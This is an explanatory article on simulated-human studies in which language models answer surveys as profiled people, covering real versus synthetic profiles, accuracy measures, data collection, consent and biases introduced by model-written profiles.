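# Real and synthetic profiles in simulated-human studies

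## What is a simulated-human study, and what is a profile?

A simulated-human study is a survey or experiment in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, answers in place of people. The researcher gives the model a description of one person and a question, records the answer, and repeats this with the next description, sometimes thousands of times. Social scientists run these studies to estimate people's opinions or test a questionnaire, and companies use them to compare product designs before real customers see them.

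Each study has four parts. The *profile* is the description of one person that the model receives; much of the literature calls it a "persona". The *task* is what the simulated person has to do, such as answer a survey question or decide whether to accept an offer of money. The *simulator* is the language model that answers as the profiled person. The *result*, usually a percentage or an average, is what the researcher gets by combining the answers. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example. To estimate how Americans aged 30 to 49 would answer a question, the researchers pick 30 profiles that fit the group and prompt the simulator once for each. The simulator returns percentages over the answer options (A: 30%, B: 40%, C: 30%), and the researchers average the 30 sets. Many other studies ask for one answer per profile and count the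 answers.

### Three uses

Most simulated-human studies aim to estimate how a group would answer. Suppose the Paris region's transport authority wants to know how many residents would support a charge for driving into the city. It needs, say, 1,000 profiles that together resemble the region's population, but no single profile has to answer as a particular resident would. Researchers call such a set of simulated respondents a *silicon sample*, whether it replaces a human sample or is used beside one.

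Predicting one person's answers is harder. A *digital twin* is a simulated respondent built from one real person's data and meant to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the simulator each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters of text, and then asked both the twin and the person new questions.

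The third use is testing a product or an AI agent on simulated users. Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, tried to predict the results of A/B tests, in which an online shop shows two versions of a page to different customers and compares the clicks. On 40 past tests, their simulated shoppers got the direction of the difference right 75 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the measure. *UXAgent* (2025) describes a system that sends simulated people through a website to look for usability problems. A language model writes their profiles from one example person and a target mix of demographics.

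Simulated users can also make the system under test look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 real people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer in a standard test of customer-service agents. The simulated customers were too cooperative and showed too little frustration, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

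### One person in five forms

A *real profile* comes from the records, answers or interview of an actual person. A *synthetic profile* describes a person who does not exist, and the procedure or model that produces it is called the *generator*. In practice, profiles are synthetic to different degrees. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into four tiers by how much of the content a language model wrote. The table below, which uses an invented woman as its example, merges two of those tiers and adds real records at the top.

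| Form | What the simulator receives | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Full real record | Woman, 46, payroll clerk, two children, two cars. Trust in local government: 3 out of 10. Prefers €50 today to €60 next month. Several hundred further answers. | Her own answers |
| Row of census microdata | 46; female; vocational certificate; household of 4; clerical employee; married; Seine-et-Marne; 2 cars | Her census form, without her name |
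| Statistically sampled attributes | 46; female; vocational certificate; household of 4; clerical employee; married; Seine-et-Marne; 2 cars | A sampling procedure fitted to census figures |
| Form filled in by a model | The same eight values, plus: income €31,000; politics centre-left; leisure gardening and yoga | Sampling for the eight values, a language model for the rest |
| Free biography written by a model | "Claire, 46, keeps the payroll in order by day and the neighbourhood garden alive at weekends. She worries about the air her children breathe…" | A few sampled values, then a language model |

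*Microdata* are census or survey files with one row per real, anonymised person. Chapuis, Taillandier and Drogoul (2022), in *Generation of Synthetic Populations in Social Simulations*, note that these files usually cover between 1 and 5 percent of a population and include few attributes, to protect privacy. Their main advantage is that each row keeps one person's attributes together, so the file holds the *joint distribution*, meaning how often each combination of values occurs (married clerks with two cars, for instance), as well as the *marginal distribution* of each attribute, meaning how often each value occurs by itself. Many published tables give only marginal distributions. A generator that draws each attribute separately from these tables can produce someone who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance, an example from Li and colleagues.

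The microdata row and the sampled profile in the table are deliberately identical, because nobody could tell a real profile from a synthetic one by reading it. The eight attributes come from *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* (2026), a study of statistically generated populations. Chapuis and colleagues describe two basic ways to build such a population. One draws new attribute values from an estimated distribution. The other copies real records, some of them many times, until the totals match the census, so each "synthetic" resident it produces has a real person's row.

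A language model starts to contribute with the form. Li and colleagues distinguish attributes that have fixed census categories, such as education and occupation, from open ones, such as political affiliation and leisure. A free biography does not use the form. The census row does not record that the woman gardens or worries about air quality, yet both details bear on how she will answer a question about a driving charge. Details that appear because the generator tends to produce them, and not because the population has them, are *injected preferences*. Li and colleagues found that simulated election results strayed further from real ones as the model-written share of the profile grew.

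Some profiles are partly real and partly synthetic, so they fit more than one category in the table. Lee and colleagues start from real people's film reviews or shopping histories, then have a language model write each person's description and guess their age, political party and nine other attributes.

### Where the method came from

Researchers were generating artificial people long before language models could simulate what those people might say. Agent-based models are computer simulations of many interacting individuals, each of whom needs attributes such as an age and a household. Gallagher, Richardson and colleagues (2017), in *SPEW*, trace one of the first sophisticated synthetic populations to TRANSIMS, a 1996 traffic simulation whose developers matched synthetic travellers to US census data. Epidemiologists later used synthetic populations to model outbreaks. By 2017, Gallagher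 and colleagues had generated more than five billion synthetic people across about 70 countries.

Three papers that first circulated between August 2022 and January 2023, and that the literature mostly cites under 2023, put a language model in the agent's place. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, coined the term "silicon sampling". For each participant in several large US surveys they wrote a short first-person backstory ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and had the model GPT-3 continue it. Their reasoning fits in one line. If V is a vote and B a backstory, then

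P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories.

GPT-3 learned from internet text written by people who do not resemble the electorate, so its own mix of backstories, P(B), is skewed. Argyle and colleagues instead took P(B) from a representative survey and used the model only for P(V | B), the vote given the backstory. This works as long as the model gets P(V | B) right. The formula also separates two ways a study can fail: the profiles can be the wrong mix of people, or the simulator can answer wrongly for a given profile. Argyle and colleagues did not suggest that the model could simulate a specific individual.

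*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) reran classic experiments with profiles that consisted of a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Olson". The larger models reproduced the known findings in three of the four experiments. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) proposed treating the model as economists treat *Homo economicus*, as a simplified human who can be given preferences and put in a situation. Its profiles could be as short as "You are a socialist". In the paper's current version, simulated socialists and libertarians judge whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm.

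### Validity and reliability

In the driving charge example, suppose the authority shows its 1,000 profiles two versions of the question, one of which adds that the money will pay for better trains. Sixty percent support the charge when shown the plain version, and 72 percent when shown the one that mentions trains.

*Internal validity* concerns whether the added sentence caused the 12-point difference. If the authority had generated a new batch of profiles for each version, and the batch that read about trains happened to own fewer cars, the difference might come from car ownership instead of the sentence.

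*External validity* is the extent to which a result holds beyond the conditions of the study. The sentence may well affect the simulated residents but not real ones, or work in the Paris region but not in Lyon, or work for a driving charge but not for a parking fee.

*External reliability* is whether the same study gives the same result when someone repeats it at another time, with another team or with another version of the model. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four decisions behind a silicon sample: the model, its temperature (a setting for randomness) or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the strategy for sampling the response scale. Two competent teams could easily choose differently on all four and get different results.

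Running the same prompts through the same model again is a poor check on a simulation's accuracy, because the results can be identical every time and still be wrong. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a case where the correct split between two answers was 70 to 30. When asked for one answer at a time, the model gave the same answer in all 200 calls, so the results left out the 30 percent of people who give the other answer. When asked in a single call to describe the split, the model gave 70 to 30.

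The same lack of variation appears in ordinary studies. In about half of the combinations of politics and price that Horton and colleagues tried, all 100 runs gave the same response. In the one experiment by Aher and colleagues that failed, most of the simulated participants knew the exact melting point of aluminium, which made them a very poor sample of the public.

### Three levels of match with human answers

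A simulation can agree with people in one respect and not in another, so calling it "accurate" requires saying in what respect. For example, four residents might rate their local trains from 1 to 5, and three simulators might try to reproduce the ratings.

| | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Resident 4 | Mean | Correlation with the residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | |
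| Simulator A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Simulator B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Simulator C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 1 |

Simulator A matches only the *item mean*, the average human answer to the question, and its answers bunch in the middle. Simulator B also matches the *distribution*, since each rating occurs exactly as often as among the residents, but it assigns the contented resident's answer to the discontented one. Simulator C has the wrong mean and distribution but perfect *individual fidelity*, meaning its answers track how each resident differs from the average.

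*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment. Randomly shuffling a set of simulated answers among the respondents preserves the mean and distribution but removes all information about individuals. Simulator C, the reverse case, is easier to repair than it looks. A researcher can use a few human answers to find that it runs one point too high, then subtract the point. No such correction can supply individual information missing from the answers.

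Which level matters depends on the use. The transport authority needs an accurate distribution, while a digital twin is of little value without individual fidelity, for which the evidence is weakest. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and tested two models. The simulated answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer of people who share the profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers. The simulators answered as a typical 46-year-old clerk with those values would, which is not how most real clerks with that profile answer.

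Some common scores hide this. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between twin and person, expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. Their twins averaged 0.748, but random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between twins and people, computed across people for each question, averaged about 0.20. Computing it this way is important because a correlation across questions for each person can be high even if every twin gives the average answer to each question, since some questions draw higher answers than others from nearly everyone.

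A simulation can match the distribution of human answers to every single question and still miss how answers to different questions are correlated. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* that a simulation may get the support for each of two policies right but miss that people who back one tend to oppose the other. They compared a model given extra training on text from particular groups with a model given only a profile. The model with extra training matched single questions better, the model with a profile did slightly better on the correlations between questions, and neither reproduced the human correlations well.

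### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Two measures are most common in the literature. *Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two answer distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. *Wasserstein distance* also takes into account how far apart the answers are. Suppose the authority now surveys real residents on the plain version of its question and compares their answers with the simulated ones.

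| | Strongly oppose | Oppose | Support | Strongly support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Simulation | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Absolute difference | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Residents, running total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Simulation, running total | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Difference of running totals | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.80, and half of that gives a total variation distance of 0.40. This means 40 percent of the simulated answers would have to move to another option to match the residents. The Wasserstein distance is the sum of the differences between the running totals, 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60. This is the smallest average number of steps per respondent that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

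Swapping the simulation's two middle figures, so that 50 percent oppose the charge and 30 percent support it, leaves the total variation distance at 0.40 but lowers the Wasserstein distance to 0.40, because every misplaced answer is now one option from where it belongs. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports both measures for this reason. When options have no order, as in a choice among parties, the number of steps between them has no meaning, so total variation is the natural choice. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulated behaviour, uses total variation because it is symmetric, bounded and easy to interpret.

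On a long ordered scale, the distance between answers matters a lot. In an example from *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), 37 percent of middle-aged American men chose 10 on a ten-point question related to religion, while the model put 90 percent of its answers on 5. Total variation does not measure distance, so it would treat those answers the same way if the model had put them on 9.

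Both numbers are hard to compare between studies. Some researchers divide the Wasserstein distance by the number of steps on the scale (here 0.60 ÷ 3 = 0.20), and Li and colleagues report one minus the distance, so that higher is better. Total variation tends to rise with the number of options. Lee and colleagues found their lowest values on a survey with about three options per question and their highest on surveys with about seven. For a small group, some of the measured distance may also be noise in the human survey because, as *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* points out, a distribution based on 15 respondents is much less stable than one based on 350.

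## What does it take to collect real profiles?

The richest real profiles come from people who agree to answer questions for a few hours, in interviews or on questionnaires. More recently, some researchers have reused answers from an existing survey.

### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected the best-known set of interviews, described in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The paper first circulated as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and they retitled and largely rewrote it in late 2026. In the summer of 2024, a recruitment firm found them US adults through an opt-in panel, an online pool of people who sign up to take paid surveys. The firm set quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and political party.

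Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which read questions aloud, transcribed the answers and used the language model GPT-4o to decide whether to ask a follow-up or move on. Park and colleagues shortened an existing script from the American Voices Project, a national interview study, because its authors had not written it for these tests. The shortened script has 99 questions, each with a time limit. "Tell me the story of your life" gets a little over ten minutes, and later questions cover work, health, debts, politics and experiences with the police. The interviewer added about 82 follow-up questions on average, and the typical participant spoke about 6,500 words.

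Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The final sample is the 1,052 people who finished both rounds. To simulate one of them, the researchers put the whole interview transcript in the prompt and asked the model to answer up to four survey questions as that person would.

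### Normalised accuracy

People do not always agree with themselves. After two weeks, participants gave the same answer to only 79.5 percent of the GSS questions, so it would be odd to expect a simulation to match 100 percent. Park and colleagues therefore divide the simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = share of the person's answers that the simulation matches ÷ share that the person repeats two weeks later

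If Claire, the invented payroll clerk, repeats 80 of 100 answers and her simulation matches 68 of her original answers, its normalised accuracy is 68 ÷ 80 = 0.85. The paper's current version gives these averages for the GSS, using an older and a newer simulator.

| What the simulator receives | Normalised, GPT-4o | Normalised, Claude Opus 5.5 | Plain accuracy, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, ideology, party | 0.71 | 0.77 | 60.4% |
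| A short self-description | 0.71 | 0.76 | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 0.82 | 0.88 | 69.3% |
| Interview | 0.83 | 0.88 | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 0.86 | 0.92 | 72.8% |

Older figures still circulate. The first version reported 0.85 for interviews, but its test included 27 questions that the interview had covered almost word for word, such as the participant's highest degree. Park and colleagues have since dropped those questions. Some papers also quote 0.74 for demographics alone, which comes from an earlier run in which the simulator received about 18 background answers but not age, party or ideology. Park and colleagues have replaced the results from that run.

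These scores are easy to overrate because giving every participant the sample's most common answer to each question would match 59.3 percent of answers, or about 0.75 after normalising. A demographic profile scores 0.77, barely better than no profile, so the interview's contribution is the increase from 0.77 to 0.88.

Whether a questionnaire works as well as an interview, as the table suggests, depends on how close the new questions are to those in the questionnaire. For example, when the simulator predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, it was given the same person's view of sex between teenagers. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and 100 participants, Park and colleagues removed the whole block of related questions, and the survey-based score fell from 0.82 to 0.77. Interviews scored 0.81 on the same people.

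Part of the interview's advantage is that it already contains some of the answers. A language model checked 200 participants' transcripts against the GSS and found that each stated the answer to about 10 percent of the questions and implied the answer to another 31 percent. For example, someone who has "been on disability for about 17 years" probably has no supervisor at work. Such clues were available for 70 percent of questions about facts and behaviour but only 26 percent of those about political attitudes and voting. There were almost none for the economic games, where interviews did not improve the predictions.

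### Four waves of questionnaires

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected profiles by questionnaire. They recruited Americans on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and asked them 500 different questions over about a month.

| Wave (2025) | Main content | Completed | Pay | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 29 January | Demographics, personality, reasoning tests | 2,509 | $7 | 44 min |
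| 2, from 4 February | Anxiety, financial literacy, attitudes to risk | 2,263 | $7 | 45 min |
| 3, from 11 February | Depression, spending habits, 40 purchase decisions | 2,252 | $7 | 33 min |
| 4, from 25 February | Repeats of the experiments and purchase decisions | 2,058 | $6, plus $10 for finishing all four | 24 min |

The researchers *hold out* 88 of the 500 questions, keeping the answers out of the profile and using them only to test the twin. These questions consist of 16 classic experiments on human judgement, spread through the first three waves, and the 40 purchase decisions, in which people see a product at a random price and decide whether to buy it. The other 412 questions make up the profile.

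Wave 4 repeated all 88 and put each participant in the same experimental condition as before. Otherwise, someone who first read about a medical programme in terms of lives saved, and a few weeks later in terms of deaths, might change her answer because of the wording and look less consistent than she is. Participants' consistency averaged 81.7 percent. This isn't directly comparable with the 79.5 percent for Park's participants, because Toubia and colleagues give partial credit for near misses on numerical questions, whereas Park's GSS figure counts only identical answers.

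Predicting answers to the held-out questions is a harder test than predicting one attitude from related ones, because the held-out questions are of a different kind from those in the profile. Peng and colleagues used this dataset for their twins, whose answers correlated only about 0.20 with those of their human counterparts.

### Reusing an existing panel

Many organisations already hold long records on the same people, from repeated surveys, loyalty cards or, as in Lee and colleagues' work, film reviews and shopping histories. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used the German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP) to test whether an ordinary survey panel is good enough for building digital twins. The SOEP has followed households for 41 years. In 2023 it interviewed more than 28,000 people and recorded over 900 answers for each, on subjects such as work, family, household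 equipment and use of time.

They built twins of 500 participants in 60 ways, combining three simulators, two ways of writing the profile, two reasoning modes and five amounts of information. They tested the twins on 183 held-out questions and collected 2.1 million answers. To vary the amount of information, they ranked the questions by entropy, a measure of how evenly people's answers spread over the options. A question that nearly everyone answers the same way has low entropy and reveals little about any one person.

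More information helped, but the gains became small once the profile contained 75 percent of the ranked questions. With the full record, a plain list of past questions and answers gave higher accuracy than a written summary of the person, for every simulator and in both reasoning modes. The list also has the advantage that no model has rewritten it. Letting the simulator reason before answering improved the correlation with real people but not the accuracy.

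The best accuracy was 78.8 percent, with partial credit for near misses, and the best correlation was 0.59. This correlation is about three times the one Peng and colleagues found, but the comparison favors the panel. Kinzinger and Hartmann took their test questions from the same survey as the profiles, so the profiles may well have still contained answers to related questions. The result is good evidence that a company can fill gaps in a survey it already runs, but much weaker evidence that the same twins could predict reactions to something the survey has never covered, such as a new charge for driving into the city.

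### Money and time

Park and colleagues paid $60 for the first round and $30 for the second, plus a bonus of up to $10 in each. According to the recruitment firm, 1,458 people finished the first round and 1,052 of them finished the second, so participants received at least $119,000, or about $113 per usable profile. Twin-2K-500 paid $37 to each person who finished, which comes to about $82,000, or $40 per usable profile. Neither total includes recruitment fees, staff or the cost of running the models. At these rates, the Paris transport authority would pay participants between $40,000 and $113,000 for its 1,000 profiles.

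A shorter interview would probably save money without losing much accuracy. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, plain accuracy on the GSS fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, and about three quarters of the advantage over demographics remained. The remaining answers still came from people who had been talking for up to two hours, so an actual 24-minute interview might give different results. Still, the experiment is a good reason to pilot a short interview before paying for a long one.

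Researchers don't need to collect profiles if a good survey has recently included their question and they only need the overall distribution of answers. The published results are cheaper and more accurate. Park and colleagues compared their participants' answers with the public results of the 2022 GSS, which had used the same questions on a different sample. The average total variation distance was 0.071, compared with 0.106 for their best simulation, which was built from both interviews and surveys. Detailed profiles are worth the money when nobody has asked the question or when the study needs to predict individuals. Even then, the profiles have to cover relevant subjects. Park and colleagues point out that an interview about fashion is of little use for predicting how people exercise.

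### Consent, privacy and access

Ordinary survey consent covers the use of someone's answers, but a digital twin produces new answers that the person never gave, possibly on subjects she would have refused to discuss. Park and colleagues spent more than six months working with their university's ethics board on this problem. They told participants that the data would go into models meant to predict their behavior, and that other academic researchers might get access to them. Participants can withdraw for 25 years after the study ends. The consent form also warned them that future models might infer more from the same interview than current ones can.

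Removing names does not make an interview anonymous. The script includes questions about the participant's date of birth, city of birth, home town at 16 and parents' occupations, and later about arrests, depression and debts. A friend or employer could recognise many people from a fraction of these answers. Questionnaires have a milder form of the same problem. Six attributes with five possible values each produce 15,625 combinations, more than seven times the number of people in Twin-2K-500, so a few ordinary facts can single someone out.

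The two American collections deal with the risk in opposite ways. Anyone can download Twin-2K-500 from the website Hugging Face. The data include each participant's region, religion, household income and answers to the anxiety and depression questionnaires. Other teams can therefore check and extend the work, but a participant who changes her mind cannot recall copies already downloaded.

Park and colleagues have published their code and overall results. Researchers can apply for the de-identified survey answers, for academic use only, but the interviews and the simulations built from them remain unreleased. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), a news article from the university's AI institute, describes an audit log in which participants can see what their simulations are doing. The restriction to academic use also affects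 Simile, a company three of the paper's authors have since founded, which sells simulations of human behaviour. Under the terms of consent, Simile cannot use these data in its products.

Consent is harder to obtain retroactively for an existing panel. Many SOEP respondents joined long before language models could imitate people, so nobody could have asked them then whether they agreed to be imitated. Data licences can also restrict which simulators a researcher may use. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose open-weight models, which researchers can run on their own computers, partly because some licences and regulations prohibit sending records to an outside company.

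### Small groups and old records

A sample of 1,000 people can include very few people from a particular group. In Park and colleagues' sample, 2.3 percent had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6 percent, which means 24 people instead of about 112. Five participants were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Weighting can make 24 people count as much as 112, but it cannot add the variety of experience that the missing 88 would have brought. A large existing panel has a clear advantage here, since 2 percent of SOEP's respondents is still 560 people.

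Dropouts add to the problem. The people who did not return for Park's second round were somewhat older and poorer than those who did, and more often male, Hispanic and Republican. Simulations of these people, based on their first-round data, were about four percentage points less accurate than simulations of the final sample. Accuracy figures that cover only people who finish every round will therefore be a little too high.

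Records also go out of date. Park's participants gave their interviews in June and July 2024, before that year's presidential election, and some will since have changed jobs, married or lost interest in politics. The two-week retest is too short to show how fast this happens. But on 108 of 131 GSS questions, participants were more consistent over those two weeks than earlier GSS reliability estimates, which came from interviews two years apart. Some of that difference is probably because people changed over the two years. Researchers who use a running panel can replace old answers with new ones, while those who collected profiles only once have to find and pay the same people again.

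### Careless and fraudulent respondents

A profile made from a real person's answers is only as accurate as those answers. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center experiment on an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults. The survey included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and nine percent said they had received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920. In all, 18 percent answered yes to at least one of the four questions.

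Pew tested two other ways to find such people. One was a commercial screening service, which flagged nearly half the sample, mostly for poor answers to an open-ended question. The other was to ask for names and addresses and keep only people who appeared in a national file of registered voters. Before any screening, 7 percent of respondents had answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, a pattern very unlikely in honest answers. Trap questions reduced this share to 1 percent and the screening service reduced it to 2 percent, but voter matching raised it to 12 percent. Honest people often declined to give their address, while many bogus respondents supplied details that matched a real voter.

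Trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic white respondents, and were also especially likely to flag those who said they were under 30. Mercer attributes this to bogus respondents who falsely claim to belong to these groups. A researcher who selects young Hispanic profiles from an opt-in dataset may therefore get an unusually large number of invented people. "Real" profiles can also contain text written by a language model, since about 1 percent of the open-ended answers appeared to come from an AI system, and Pew may have missed subtler cases.

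Bogus answers shift the averages of a large survey somewhat, but they do more damage to digital twins, because a twin of a bogus respondent represents nobody. Both American collections used opt-in recruitment, so they could contain bogus answers too. Toubia and colleagues found that their participants reproduced nearly all the known results of the 16 experiments, which would be unlikely if many had clicked at random. The retest gives some protection for individual profiles, since a random clicker will seldom give the same answers twice, but it does not catch someone who says yes to everything both times. Trap questions are cheap and catch such people, so a new collection should include them along with a retest. According to Mercer, surveys that recruit people offline by random sampling are generally free of the problem, though they cost more to set up.

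### Answers the simulator may already have seen

The other risk comes from the simulator's training data, which may include published survey results and even individual respondents' answers. A simulator that has memorised an old survey's results can reproduce them from almost any set of profiles. The test would then look like a success, even though the simulator might do badly on a question nobody has asked before.

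Asking the model what it remembers is a limited check. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), the researchers asked three models, without giving them any profile, for the published distribution of answers to each of their questions from the 2022 GSS. They made each request ten times, and the models always replied that they did not recall the figures. The researchers note that this check covers only the published totals, so the models may or may not have trained on individual respondents' answers. A model may also use information it cannot recite on request.

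Dates are more useful. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) restricts its GSS data to 2016 to 2024, partly because decades-old results are more likely to be in the training data, but describes this as only a partial solution. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) includes a survey on the 2025 German election. Most of the simulators it tested came out before the survey's interviews began, and the rest shortly afterwards, so the results are unlikely to be in their training data.

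Private data offer similar protection. A model is unlikely to have memorised the answers of Park's participants, because the researchers never posted them openly, though it may well have learned how Americans in general answer the GSS. The held-out answers in Twin-2K-500, by contrast, have been on a public website since 2025, so they may be in the training data of any model trained after that. A team that uses the dataset to test a new simulator should therefore add some questions of its own and keep the answers private until the test is over.

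## How do a model's own preferences get into the profiles it writes?

When a language model writes a synthetic profile, it guesses the details that an interview would have collected. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which gives the model a person's sex, age, education and income. The prompt tells the model to act as "a creative writer whose job is to turn dry demographic data" into a realistic description of 120 to 150 words. The description should cover the person's name, race, personality, hobbies, occupation, family situation, most memorable experience and current goal in life. The four facts don't determine any of these, so the model fills them in with whatever its training has led it to associate with, say, a 46-year-old woman on a middle income.

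### What one invented detail does to a result

The formula that Argyle and colleagues used for votes can be extended to show where such guesses enter. Let *d* stand for the demographics that the researcher supplies and *z* for an attribute that the researcher leaves out and the generator adds. Then

simulated share = Σ P(answer | d, z) × P_generator(z | d) × P(d), summed over all values of d and z.

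As in the original formula, P(d) is the demographic mix and P(answer | d, z) comes from the simulator. The middle factor is how often the generator gives attribute z to people with demographics d. It should match the frequency in the real population, but nothing in the procedure ensures that.

Suppose z is "worries about air quality", which is true of 30 percent of Paris residents. Of those who worry, 90 percent support the driving charge, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. The simulator reproduces both support figures exactly, but the generator writes the worry into 60 percent of the profiles.

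- With the true share: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.34
- With the generator's share: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.58

Support for the charge rises from a clear minority to a majority, even though every simulated resident answers exactly as a real person with that profile would. The 24-point error is the generator's overstatement of the attribute (0.60 − 0.30) multiplied by the difference the attribute makes to the answer (0.90 − 0.10). An injected preference therefore causes little error when it is only weakly related to the answer. If the generator overstated gardening by the same 30 points, and gardeners were 5 points more likely to support the charge, the error would be 1.5 points.

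A larger sample doesn't remove this bias. With a million profiles instead of 1,000, the transport authority would still report 58 percent, but the margin of error would shrink from 3 points to 0.1.

The generator can also go wrong when it has the right figure. It might correctly report that 30 percent of residents worry about air quality, yet write every profile as a resident who doesn't, much like the model that could describe a 70 to 30 split but gave the same answer 200 times. The estimate would then fall to 10 percent.

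If the researcher also leaves the demographics to the model, P(d) becomes another guess. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's software for synthetic data, mentions a trial in which a language model generated profiles of Americans without census figures. The model failed to reproduce the age distribution or combinations such as education by place and sex.

### More model-written text, more drift

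Li and colleagues tested what happens as a model writes more of the profile, using their four tiers, which run from sampled census attributes alone to a free biography. They generated about a million profiles with six open models. They then had the simulated people vote in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections and answer 500 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions.

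When the model wrote more of the profile, the simulated population's votes and opinions moved further to the left, and the descriptions became more positive in tone. The change in tone matters even for questions unrelated to political parties. A generator that mostly writes about contented people leaves out the opinions about public services held by people who are in debt, ill or angry with their local council.

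Cheerfulness also appears in profiles of people outside the United States. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, Prama, Dodds and Danforth compared people in Bangladesh with eight model-generated personas, such as a Muslim and a political supporter. The models' text scored 5.99 for positive sentiment, compared with 5.60 for the people's.

Telling the generator to be neutral changed little in experiments by Li and colleagues. This is unsurprising, since the instruction contains no information about the population. Drawing attributes from survey data would supply that information, for example that 30 percent of residents worry about air quality.

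The models generally leaned left, but one, Yi-34B, leaned right. Researchers therefore can't correct for the lean by shifting all results a few points to the right, because both its direction and its size depend on the model.

The models in this experiment belong to the generation of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which came out in 2024, so the size of their drift is a poor guide to how much a model from late 2026 would drift. Li and colleagues published the profiles, so anyone can run the same comparison with a newer model.

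### Five populations from the same questionnaires

The generators in that experiment started from census demographics, but in *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave theirs none, which makes each model's defaults easy to see. They gave five models the same 826 completed personality questionnaires, each with 24 yes-or-no questions such as "Are you a talkative person?" The models described the person behind each questionnaire, including gender, race, religion, politics and sexual orientation. The researchers repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

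| Share of profiles (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 91 | 26 | 88 | 22 | 0 |
| White | 89 | 99 | 62 | 99 | 100 |
| Christian | 4 | 13 | 0 | 61 | 76 |
| Progressive | 16 | 35 | 9 | 37 | 65 |
| Conservative | 0 | 0 | 1 | 43 | 33 |
| LGBTQ+ | 0 | 30 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Personality cannot explain why one model wrote 91 percent women and another wrote none, because both were given the same answers. Chance cannot explain it either, because the standard deviation of each share across the ten rounds was below 3 percentage points. A team that reran its study with the same generator would be reassured by the stable results, even though switching generators would give it a different population.

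The study has no human benchmark, because GPT-4o filled in the questionnaires, playing students who were about 19 years old on average and nearly 80 percent female. The generators, which did not receive this information, wrote profiles of people who averaged 28 to 32 years old and lived mostly in large American cities. None of the five wrote a Muslim or Jewish profile. Without real respondents, nobody can say what share of conservatives would be correct for these questionnaires, although 0 percent and 43 percent cannot both be right.

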